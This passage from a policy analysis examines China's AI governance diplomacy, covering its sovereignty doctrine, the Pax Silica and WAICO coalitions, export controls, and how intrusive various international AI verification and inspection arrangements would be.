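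Some of the Initiative's best-known wording was also a year old and came from arms control. In November 2022, Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, presented a paper on AI ethics in Geneva to the parties to a treaty on conventional weapons, Xinhua (2022) reported. In that paper, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), the Chinese government already opposed "exclusive groups" and the malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development. It also asked for "full respect" for each country's approach to AI governance, in nearly the same words as the Initiative, but the paper's recommendations do not mention sovereignty.

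The next table sorts the main phrases by where China or others had used them before.

| Wording in the Initiative or the 2026 paper | Earlier use in internet texts | Earlier use elsewhere | Likelier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers must obey local law | White paper of 2010; Xi in 2015 | Any state's ordinary jurisdiction over its territory | Internet doctrine |
| No interference through a technological lead | Code of 2011; China's submission of 2021 | – | Internet doctrine |
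| "Multilateral, democratic, and transparent" internet governance | Xi in 2015, and nearly the same in the code of 2011 | – | Internet doctrine |
| Non-interference in internal affairs | Xi in 2015 | Five Principles of 1954 | General diplomacy |
| No hegemony | Xi in 2015 | Shanghai Communiqué of the US and China, 1972 | General diplomacy |
| Equality whatever the social system | Equality alone | Peaceful coexistence, the last of the Five Principles | General diplomacy |
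| No exclusive groups | Xi's complaint in 2015 about decisions by "only a few parties" | AI ethics paper of 2022 | Arms control diplomacy |

The 2026 position paper has the clearest traces of the internet doctrine. It contains Xi's 2015 phrase about a multilateral, democratic and transparent system, and its closing paragraph repeats almost word for word his sentence on the importance of a "secure, stable and prosperous cyberspace". Chinese diplomats wrote the paper for a UN forum on cyber security, so they would naturally have started from earlier cyber papers. The repetition therefore shows that they have extended the internet doctrine to AI, but not that China's other positions on AI came from it.

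The July 2025 action plan is a better test, because it is about AI throughout and came from an AI conference. It mentions sovereignty only twice, first in a list of general principles in the preamble and then in the eleventh point, in connection with a "multilateral global digital governance system" under the UN, which covers digital policy as a whole. The plan has no clause on hegemony, interference or exclusive groups, and most of its thirteen points deal with matters such as data, standards, energy and training. This suggests that Chinese officials can leave out most of the internet doctrine when they write about AI for a broad audience.

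Even the term "digital sovereignty" was already in use when China presented it. Wang quotes a July 2025 statement on AI in which the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, described digital sovereignty and the right to development as the key to global AI governance.

Wang's position lies between the two explanations. She finds that China's approach to AI closely tracks its aims for the internet but also matches its conduct in UN human rights bodies, where it puts state authority first and tries to limit the role of civil society. Judging by the wording alone, the rule for suppliers probably comes from the internet doctrine, while the clauses on equality and exclusive groups probably do not. The rest of the wording is too common in Chinese diplomacy to support either explanation.

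### Who writes the texts

The AI wording is more likely to have come from the internet wording if the same body wrote both, and several of the same bodies handle both subjects. Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released the text that Xi had announced. A Commerce Ministry website later reposted the Cyberspace Administration's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and gave the regulator's site as its source. The regulator may not have drafted the text, but the choice of an internet regulator to release it suggests that the government saw AI as partly that regulator's responsibility.

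The regulator has more influence at home. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes it as decisive in AI policy because it is responsible for online content. The regulator issued the main rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI between 2021 and 2023. These rules often rest on the Cybersecurity Law and two later laws on data, so part of China's AI regulation has its legal basis in internet legislation. In September 2024, the national standards committee for cybersecurity published an AI Safety Governance Framework to give the Initiative more substance. The committee also released it in English, which it rarely does.

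Qiao-Franco and van Beek find that the science ministry, which oversees research, and the industry ministry, which oversees commercial uses, generally want looser controls than the internet regulator does. They expected these two ministries to gain influence as the government worried about growth and about falling behind the United States. They also conclude that technical, economic and social considerations drive AI policy more than ideology does. In their account, officials often quote Xi's security concepts to signal loyalty to national strategy, without drawing specific rules from them. Officials may also use the language of sovereignty this way, and if so, it is poor evidence of what a ministry will do.

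The foreign ministry's arms control department is linked to both the AI ethics paper of 2022 and the cyber governance paper of 2026, which the ministry keeps in that department's section of its website. The ethics paper refers back to the ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), on the military uses of AI. The ministry's Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs led the delegation that presented the 2026 paper in New York. The department's involvement fits either explanation, since diplomats who work on both weapons and computer networks could have carried phrases from the internet to AI, or from arms control to both.

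The World Internet Conference provides the most direct connection. Its *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, which covers developments up to 2024, lists fifteen institutions as joint sponsors, including the three that wrote the first paper on cyber sovereignty in 2019. The report puts respect for national sovereignty first among its principles for AI.

In the AI report, countries have the right to choose their "technological development models and governance plans based on national conditions", which is close to the right of independence in the cyber sovereignty papers. The institutes dropped the ban on outside interference, which Wuhan University and its partners had attached to that right in 2020, but added the Initiative's rule that AI suppliers must respect the laws of the receiving country. So the scholars who know the internet doctrine best have carried it over to AI, but they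 still listed whether and how the principle of national sovereignty applies to AI as an open issue, and their report does not have the government's authority behind it.

### A statistical test

In *Exploring China's cyber sovereignty concept and artificial intelligence governance model*, Hung (2025) used machine learning to look for the connection between the two. Hung collected speeches, documents, press releases and state-media articles from Chinese government websites, in Chinese and English, up to 21 November 2023, and used texts from American government agencies as a baseline. After Hung removed duplicates and irrelevant results, 689 texts remained.

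Hung used topic modelling, in which a program groups words that tend to occur together into topics, without a preset list of themes. Hung chose a version that allows topics to overlap, since subjects such as security and sovereignty often do. The 18 models covered three subjects (cyber governance, cyber sovereignty and AI) in three groups of texts (Chinese texts in Chinese, Chinese texts in English, and American texts). Hung ran each combination once on whole documents and once on a shorter version that kept only the sentences with a keyword and those next to them. Hung named each topic after reading the ten documents in which it was most prominent.

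In the Chinese texts on cyber governance, sovereignty was a recurring topic and appeared alongside national security. American texts on the subject mostly criticised China's model or defended the multistakeholder one. Topics in the Chinese texts on AI included ethics, safety, data security, international cooperation and fair participation for developing countries, but not sovereignty.

Hung nonetheless concludes that China is "extrapolating its sovereigntist view of cyber governance" to AI. Hung argues that China's texts on cyber governance and AI both stress national security, state control and equal participation, and that both describe cooperation mainly between governments. American texts on AI focus more on issues such as discrimination by algorithms.

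This conclusion goes further than the results. The American baseline shows that the two governments write differently about AI, but not where the Chinese wording came from. Hung would have needed Chinese texts from unrelated fields, such as trade or climate, to show that. If equal participation and cooperation between governments were just as prominent there, their presence in AI texts would not be evidence that the wording came from the internet doctrine.

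The absence of a sovereignty topic is also inconclusive, because a topic model picks out main themes and sovereignty takes up one of the Initiative's eleven proposals. Diplomats can attach great weight to a single clause that such a model would miss. The timing also limits the study. When Hung stopped collecting data, the Initiative was only about five weeks old and the other AI texts compared above, apart from the ethics paper, did not yet exist. Hung also acknowledges that a researcher has to decide by hand what each topic means and which to discard as irrelevant.

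These judgements seem to have affected the result. Hung was surprised by a Chinese text that gave companies, engineers and individual citizens a role in governing the internet, and dismissed it as probably an outlier. But the passage closely matches the fifth proposal in Xi's 2015 speech, one of the doctrine's founding texts. China has combined state leadership with a role for others since that speech, so treating that role as an anomaly makes the doctrine look simpler than it is.

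### What is new in the AI texts

The largest additions deal with the technology itself. The Initiative says that research and development bodies should make AI easier to explain and predict, ensure that it "always remains under human control", and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Xi's 2015 speech has no equivalent, because the risks he described came from those who misused a network, such as criminals, terrorists and hostile states.

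Human control was already part of Chinese AI policy by then. Xi told the Party's Politburo in 2018 that AI had to be "safe, reliable and controllable", as Qiao-Franco and van Beek report. In its 2022 ethics paper, China wrote that governments should keep worst-case scenarios in mind and require developers to avoid prematurely using technologies that could have serious consequences. It also wanted AI to gradually become "verifiable", a word missing from the English text of the Initiative a year later. In both texts, developers must keep AI under control, and in the 2022 paper their own government is supposed to enforce that duty.

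The Initiative also adds open source, calling on countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology available to the public on open-source terms. The action plan is more detailed, with cross-border open-source communities and shared technical documentation. An open model can strengthen sovereignty, since a government that runs it on its own servers depends less on a foreign supplier. But it also weakens state control, because anyone who has downloaded the model can alter it, and its country of origin cannot take it back. The plan sets some limits on openness, with safety guidelines for open-source communities and a promise of free flow only for "non-sensitive technology resources".

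China's call for an international AI institution under the UN resembles its 2010 request for a UN body to run the internet. Unlike the AI proposal, the earlier one would have taken authority away from an existing organisation, ICANN.

The wording on risk testing has developed the most. In 2023 China proposed a testing and assessment system "based on AI risk levels" without saying whether it would be national or international. The Shanghai declaration of July 2024 encouraged countries to set up such systems in light of their own conditions, which made testing a national task. Two months later, in a plan to help developing countries with AI, China supported a cross-border framework for assessing risks under the UN. The 2025 action plan included platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. By July 2026 China was asking for "global standards" and a global system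 for testing the risk levels of large AI models.

China claims digital sovereignty for every state in the same position paper that contains its broadest proposal for common safety tests. Common standards would be compatible with that claim if each government tested the models in its own territory and others accepted the results. China did not say in any of these texts who would carry out the tests, or whether a foreign expert could examine a Chinese model.

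## The objection to exclusive groups and ideological lines, and what China offers instead

When China asked for global AI testing standards in July 2026, it did not say who would write them. Its diplomats have been clearer that this should not be done by coalitions that a few countries form among themselves, which they call "exclusive groups", "exclusive clubs" or "small circles". They also accuse governments that choose AI partners by political system or values of drawing "ideological lines".

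### The argument

Chinese officials usually state the objection in a sentence or two. The fuller argument behind it is that all states are legally equal and each may choose its own political system, so a country does not lose rights because others dislike its system. AI also affects every country, so on this view a coalition whose members chose one another for their values has no standing to make rules for everyone else, or to deny others a technology they need for their development.

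The claim about rules has a firm legal basis, since a treaty creates no duties for states that have not accepted it. But coalitions influence outsiders through trade and rarely try to bind them directly. If Europe, Japan and the United States all required the same safety test for AI models, a Chinese company would have to pass it to sell its models there, even though the Chinese government had no part in designing the test. International law generally allows this, and China similarly requires foreign companies to obey Chinese law in China.

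The claim about denial is weaker, because sovereign equality also leaves each state free to choose its trading partners. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervention, and that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty requires it. China can cite such a treaty, because members of the World Trade Organization have promised, with exceptions, not to limit exports. In December 2022 it challenged American controls on chip exports there. The United States replied that the controls were a matter of national security, which it believes the organisation has no authority to judge.

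Chinese officials also call AI "a shared asset of humanity", which would strengthen the claim if they meant it literally. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for instance, makes the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and no state may claim them. No treaty gives AI that status. China would probably not want one, since other states could then demand a say over Chinese models, which China considers subject to its own jurisdiction.

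### Chips and the Security Council speech

The grievance behind these phrases is mainly about chips. Developers train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips. American companies such as Nvidia design most of these, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export the most powerful of these chips, and equipment for making them, to China. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American tools or software. The US government said it wanted to keep the technology away from China's military. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies build some of the most advanced chip-making machines, restricted their own exports in 2023.

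In July of that year, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI rules should suit each country's own social characteristics. He complained that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. In *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, Huang, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, identified the target as the American chip controls. Huang thought China was falling behind on the most advanced systems and had begun to use general statements about AI governance to protect its access to the technology.

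Zhang's phrase fits the coordination with Tokyo and The Hague better than the American export rules alone, since several governments were then limiting what China could buy without giving it a say. The timing supports Huang's reading, but China had already opposed "exclusive groups" in its AI ethics paper of November 2022, only a month after the American controls began. The chip controls may therefore have prompted the phrase as well as the speech.

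The complaint also applies to an older type of coalition that has little to do with chips. Fifteen members, including the European Union, founded the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and spoke of their "shared democratic values". In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a code of conduct that asks companies developing advanced AI to have outsiders test their systems. China had no part in either. Neither group supplies or withholds chips, so China's objection to them can only be about who writes the rules.

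### Pax Silica

The United States has since built a much larger coalition for AI supplies. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership covering the minerals, energy and chips that AI requires. Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* agree that "a reliable supply chain is indispensable to our mutual economic security". *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, lists nine members, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan, the European Union and Canada were among the guests. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China.

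Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the coalition, has described it as defensive. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said that opponents were using supply chains for political coercion and dependency as "a leash". But he also said that the United States had to ensure that "American-led systems are the global default". That aim goes well beyond protecting supplies, and it makes China's complaint about hegemony easier to understand.

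India joined Pax Silica in February 2026. At the ceremony, Helberg presented the partnership as promoting open and democratic innovation, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that 35 countries signed a related declaration on AI opportunity in June. The signatories prefer pro-growth policies to strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Ten more countries joined Pax Silica itself that week.

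In August, journalists asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a reported US plan to write to the signatories of a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", apparently the June declaration. The United States would tell them that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". Spokesman Lin Jian answered that all countries had the right to choose their partners and asked for respect for their digital sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

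This is the strongest argument for China's objection, because a government that tells its partners which other groups they may join restricts their choice, whatever it thinks of those groups. But the right Lin described also protects the countries that choose Pax Silica. India and the United Arab Emirates exercised that right when they signed, and on China's own principle nobody else may object.

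The dispute reached Latin America in September, after the US embassy in Panama presented a trial platform for checking the origin, handling and legal compliance of cargo such as AI equipment, chips and critical minerals. Some media saw the platform as a way to enforce a technology blockade on China. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) quotes a reserved answer from another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who called for AI development to be open and inclusive.

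### The "digital iron curtain" and the San Francisco Declaration

Premier Li Qiang said at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026 that China would respect other countries' legitimate cybersecurity concerns but opposed a "digital iron curtain" (Tao and Yin, 2026, *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*). The expression recalls Winston Churchill's 1946 description of a divided Europe. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, repeated the phrase that day in reply to a question that mentioned an "overstretched concept of security".

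Li was thus objecting to more than limits on chip exports. Governments have also used security arguments to keep Chinese telecommunications equipment and apps out of their own markets. Li accepted that some concerns are legitimate, and therefore that not every barrier is ideological, but he gave no test for telling a legitimate concern from an excuse. Mao was less conciliatory on 12 November, when the BBC asked about a spy scandal involving Nvidia. She accused the United States of fabricating spy stories as a pretext for technology restrictions (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, 2026).

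Ten members of Pax Silica then signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's purpose as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The signatories agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a joint task, according to *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

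On 16 November Bloomberg asked Mao whether the agreement would affect the coming meeting between Xi and President Trump. She called AI a shared asset of humanity and said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026). She did not name the United States, threaten any response or say whether Xi would raise the matter. Her restraint may be explained by a planned summit of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents, which she called groundbreaking at the same briefing.

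Eight days later, 张 criticized the declaration more bluntly in the science ministry's newspaper. *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (2026) argued that the declaration turned supply chains into tools of strategic competition and everyone's right to participate into a privilege that a few countries grant. 张 also predicted that the pact would fail. Buying only from allies is expensive, and an Associated Press investigation in June had found that export controls were helping Chinese chip companies grow while weakening Nvidia's position in China. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) made the case in English.

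The controls could be both harmful and self-defeating if they hold back Chinese AI developers now while giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to catch up. But as those chipmakers become more successful, China needs access to American chips less, and its complaint becomes more about principle.

Of Mao's two charges, "exclusive" fits the San Francisco Declaration better than "ideological". The signatories include two Gulf monarchies, and Pax Silica also includes Kazakhstan, which has never been a liberal democracy. The members share good relations with Washington and have something to contribute to the supply chain. Helberg's remark about democratic innovation gives China some grounds for calling the group ideological, but the membership does not support that charge.

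### The UN as the main forum

China instead proposes making the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. If the objection to exclusive groups is that they leave out people affected by their decisions, the UN is an obvious remedy. It has 193 member states, and the developing countries that the G7 leaves out are a large majority of them. Huang observed that developing nations "call the shots" at the UN, unlike in the G7 or the OECD, a body of mostly rich economies.

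The UN has begun to build such a forum. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance that is open to all governments. The dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and Brookings reported the following month that it was moving towards a second.

China gives up little by choosing the UN. The General Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding, and China can veto any binding measure in the Security Council. Deciding by consensus, as China prefers, would give every government, including its own, something close to a veto elsewhere too. The same features make the UN slow, a serious drawback when AI changes within months. Universal membership also does not guarantee that the states with the most advanced AI will take part seriously. Common Dreams reported from a meeting in New Delhi that the United States has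 rejected global governance of AI outright.

China has also worked outside the UN. In September 2026 it agreed with the United States on a line for telling each other about serious AI incidents. That is sensible for two countries that need to reach each other quickly, but it is also rule-making by a very small group. Chinese officials could answer that the arrangement imposes nothing on anyone else, but much the same is true of many of the coalitions they criticise.

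### WAICO

Li Qiang proposed a Chinese-initiated AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*, officials at the time described it as a "useful supplement" to the UN and said each member could develop AI in line with its own circumstances. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in the audience.

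The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Members commit to the purposes of the UN Charter and to extensive consultation, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports. CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists a people-centred approach to AI. Almost any international body could adopt these principles, and they do not specify how WAICO will take decisions.

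WAICO's founders are a varied group. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African countries. Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan also signed. SESEC, a European office that follows standard-setting in China, reported in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that eight more countries joined soon afterwards and that WAICO was still finalising its leadership and governance.

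The clearest description of WAICO's safety work predates the organisation. In 2025, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Guidelines can be useful, particularly to governments with few AI specialists. But WAICO could draft them without access to anyone's models or data centres, and guidelines alone don't enable members to check whether others follow them. To run the global testing system that China proposed to the UN in the same month as Ma's statement, WAICO would need its members to provide trained evaluators and let it examine their companies' models.

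| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Washington, December 2025 | Shanghai, July 2026 |
| Legal form | Declarations of intent | Organisation created by an intergovernmental agreement |
| Members | Nine in Elcano's account of its formation, more than twenty by June 2026 | 29 founders and eight that joined soon afterwards |
| Admission | Partners that the coalition trusts | Any willing government, according to China |
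| Main work | Securing chips, minerals and energy | Cooperation, training and, initially, guidelines |
| Belongs to both | Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan |

### Whether WAICO is a club of its own

WAICO is open to the same criticisms that China makes of other groups. It operates outside the UN system, and Caixin Global (2026) links it to Beijing's ambition to lead in AI standards and infrastructure. Even with the eight members that joined later, it includes fewer than a fifth of UN member states, which by China's own argument is too few to make rules for the rest of the world. About as many countries signed the American declaration on AI opportunity.

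China's main reply is that WAICO is open to any willing government, as Ma said in 2025 it would be. Its founders have different political systems, and include Brazil and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections, as well as Cuba, which does not. Guterres's attendance also suggests that the UN does not regard WAICO as a rival. *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presents WAICO as a response to calls from the Global South.

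Open admission only partly answers the charge of exclusion. Members may still have little influence, because China proposed the organisation, provides its headquarters and has by far the largest AI industry among the known founders. In 2023, Huang warned against leaving developing countries with only those forums in which China has too much leverage. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would also have trouble joining, because China considers it part of its territory and opposes its membership of organisations of states. Taiwan does take part in Pax Silica, though only as a guest.

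What outsiders stand to lose is a better measure of a group's exclusivity than how many members it has. A country outside WAICO may miss some training and have no vote on its guidelines, while a country that Pax Silica's members distrust may find it harder to buy the chips that advanced AI depends on. China leads WAICO, but the group's effects have so far been much less exclusive than Pax Silica's. That could change if WAICO's members required imported AI products to meet its standards, because foreign companies would then have to follow rules that their governments did not help write.

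### China's own restrictions

China also restricts exports. Since August 2023 its exporters have needed licences to sell gallium and germanium abroad, two metals used in chips and other electronics. In December 2024, a day after Washington widened its chip controls, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. It suspended that ban in November 2025 for about a year. In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earth elements, which are important in magnets and motors. Some car factories abroad had to stop production when supplies ran short.

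The Chinese Ministry of Commerce went further in October 2025. Under its new rules, foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export certain goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. Officials would have decided case by case on applications involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. After Xi and Trump met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the rules for a year.

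The October rules closely resembled the American controls that China condemns. They reached goods made abroad, used dominance in one part of the supply chain as leverage, and named advanced chips and AI as special concerns. They are also hard to reconcile with the complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction" in Chinese institutes' 2023 paper on cyber sovereignty.

China defends its controls as a lawful licensing system that applies to all countries and does not stop legitimate civilian trade. It also cites national security, as Washington does. The claim of equal treatment does not hold for the ban on gallium and germanium, which targeted a single country. A better defence is that China was retaliating, and would have had less reason to do so if the United States had not restricted chips first. But retaliation still uses technological advantage against another country's development, and many of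 the companies that ran short of rare earths were in countries that had imposed no controls on China. China can say with some justification that it did not form an exclusive group to impose its controls, but that may not matter to buyers who cannot get parts.

The record is different for AI models. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released many of their best models for anyone to download, and Li promised at Wuzhen to "promote technology transfer and knowledge sharing". Few American companies share their leading models as freely. People in China have less access to models shared abroad. An editor's note in Huang's column called China's support for open-source AI awkward, because the country's internet regulator had recently blocked Hugging Face, an American site where developers share such models.

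### What developing countries have chosen

China's offer is attractive to many governments for practical reasons. Along with WAICO, China announced 5,000 places on specialised AI courses for developing countries, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), an introduction to the Shanghai conference by CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University. Open models let a country start without buying expensive access from a foreign company. Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist, built a system called Sunflower on Alibaba's Qwen to give Ugandan farmers advice on weather and crops in local languages. Xinhua reports that he chose Qwen because it was cheaper, easier to adapt and better at Ugandan languages.

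Such reasons can outweigh worries about political bias in Chinese models, since a farmer asking about rain may never encounter that bias. Foreign guests at Wuzhen also praised openness, including a Ghanaian internet executive and Spain's second deputy prime minister, Yolanda Díaz, who said "what we want is open-source and inclusive AI". But Chinese state media chose which guests to quote, and speaking at a conference doesn't commit anyone to China's views on sovereignty.

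Votes and signatures are better evidence of support. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 states sponsored. Because the United States was one of them, the resolution shows that the aim is popular but not that its supporters share China's objection to coalitions. WAICO, which involves a more definite commitment, attracted 29 founders.

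Several developing countries have also joined the American side. The National's list of Pax Silica participants includes India, Argentina, the Philippines, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO three weeks later, and would be in a difficult position if Washington enforced a rule against "duplicative initiatives" that covered it.

张 cites a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that many middle powers had not taken sides and were taking part in several AI initiatives at once. 张 presents this as evidence against the San Francisco Declaration, but it is equally evidence that China has not won these countries over. They seem to agree with China that nobody should make them choose, and to act on this by accepting chips from one side and training or models from the other.

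### Private rule-makers

China's objection to rule-making by small groups extends to companies. In its July 2026 position paper, it wrote that private sector governance should not replace state governance. China made a similar argument about ICANN and domain names, but for AI the most important private rules are those that developers set for their own models.

Chinese officials have reasons to distrust rules set by AI companies. Companies answer to their owners and to the law of their home country, and most of the leading AI developers outside China are American. A rule they adopt can therefore affect China much as a rule from Washington would. In September 2025, for example, the American developer Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from China and other countries where it does not offer its products, wherever those companies are based. Anthropic, not a government,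 drew this ideological line, and its reasons included the risks of control from "authoritarian regions".

Other governments have been giving companies a larger role. Brookings found in August 2026 that corporate leaders were taking part in international AI governance, including at the G7. A new AI for Good Global Commission pairs chief executives with heads of state. Companies' involvement is useful because they know their models better than any ministry does. But it also lets businesses help write the rules meant to restrain them, a worry shared by many people who have no sympathy for Beijing. The European Union, too, has passed binding AI legislation instead of relying on companies' promises.

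Read literally, the word "replace" in China's sentence leaves room for companies to make safety pledges, such as a promise to test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed such commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic set through an industry alliance with close ties to the industry ministry. China evidently tolerates pledges but prefers to keep them where the state can influence them.

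A pledge between leading American and Chinese developers to stop training at some level of risk cannot replace an agreement between governments, because Beijing would still claim the right to decide whether the Chinese companies should stop. A Chinese company's promise is therefore less reliable without official support, but with it could be more reliable than an American company's, because the Chinese government has strong means of making companies comply.

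Whether China would object to outside evaluators would depend largely on how others used their findings. Private groups such as METR, an American non-profit, test AI models by agreement with the developers. China's wording would allow a Chinese company to invite such a group, provided the government consented and treated the results as advice. China would have much more reason to object if companies needed a private evaluator's certificate to sell a model around the world, because the evaluator would then be doing a regulator's job. A state body such as Britain's AI Security Institute would avoid that objection, but it works for a foreign government.

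Beijing would most readily accept an evaluator it had approved itself. Other governments would then have to decide how far to trust the results, since the same state would be approving the evaluator and promoting the companies being evaluated. Private evaluators have a similar problem when they depend on developers for access or money, but a foreign government can at least hire a different evaluator.

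## Which AI safety commitments the doctrine obstructs

How much a proposal for checking AI intrudes on a state's sovereignty depends on whether the checking happens inside the state's territory, who does it, and who decides on access and on the consequences of a bad result. A Chinese evaluator who tests a Chinese model in a Shanghai laboratory and reports to a Chinese ministry raises no question of sovereignty. Most proposals fall between that and an international inspector who could enter the same laboratory at a day's notice and stop its work, and whose powers would raise nearly every such question.

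### Access and decisions

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs or data centres, and sorts them mainly by how much access they require. Some, such as satellite photography, need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Others need its approval or depend on rules about advanced chips.

The size of the concession also depends on who makes the decisions. China could count the chips in a data centre itself and send the figure abroad. Letting a foreign engineer count them would give an outsider access, but China would still decide how to respond to the result. Letting the engineer's employer close the data centre would be a larger concession, because China would give up that decision too.

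The doctrine does not always favour the verification method that requires the least cooperation from China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking compliance with rules on large AI projects, one of which is intelligence work, including cyber operations. A foreign agency that hacked a Chinese laboratory to check its compliance with a treaty would need no right of access, but it would break the ban on digital espionage that China set out for the UN in 2021, whereas an inspector who visited with China's permission would not.

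### From shared principles to a power to halt training

The table ranks seven commitments from least to most intrusive. China's main texts on cyberspace and AI have no clause on foreign inspection of AI, so the last column is an inference from their more general wording.

| Commitment | Who checks, and where | Who decides on access and consequences | Part of the doctrine concerned | Position in China's texts |
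|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Nobody | Each state | Equality, in drafting them | Favoured |
| Incident notices | Each state, at home | Each state | Jurisdiction over data | Allowed if voluntary |
| National testing to common standards | Each state, at home | Each state | Equality, in writing the standards | Favoured if the standards are global |
| Exchange of test results | Each state, at home; others read the results | Each state, until it has sent them | Jurisdiction over data | Allowed if voluntary |
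| Records of computing use attested by chips | Devices inside the country; analysts possibly abroad | The parties, by agreement | Jurisdiction over infrastructure and data | Allowed with permission |
| On-site inspection | Foreigners, inside the country | The host, or the parties by treaty | Jurisdiction; the ban on access without permission | Allowed with permission |
| International body able to halt training | International staff, inside the country or remotely | The body | Independence and jurisdiction | Forbidden if imposed; hard to square with independence even by consent |

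A government gives up little by agreeing to shared principles that it helped to write. After Trump and Xi met in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Such a protocol would fit the doctrine easily, since both governments want to control who has access to powerful technology.

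Incident notices require slightly more, because a government has to admit that something went wrong. The US and China agreed on a channel for them in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller arrangement, with shared definitions, routine exchanges of information, procedures for notices, and consultation and review after an incident. The review is the most sensitive part, because one government would be asking the other why its safeguards had failed, but the state that suffered the incident would still choose its answers. This kind of cooperation has some support in China. Writing from Tsinghua University in September 2026, Xiao (2026) argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist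 alongside competition.

A common testing standard limits a state's freedom to regulate. But China itself asked for global standards in July 2026, so it evidently considers such a standard a breach of sovereignty only if a few countries write it for everyone else.

When governments exchange test results, each learns something it could use against the other, such as which Chinese models are good at finding software flaws. The recipient also has to trust that the tests took place as described. Baker and colleagues point out that a test result means little unless the verifier knows which model, data and code the developer used. A government that takes test results seriously will therefore soon want some evidence from inside the data centre.

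A chip with suitable security features could supply part of that evidence by keeping a record of its work and signing it cryptographically, so that others can detect a forgery. Alternatively, engineers could attach devices that intercept traffic between chips, or check whether a data centre's power use matches the declared work. No foreigner has to be present once the equipment is running, but equipment that is foreign or vetted by foreigners stays in the country permanently.

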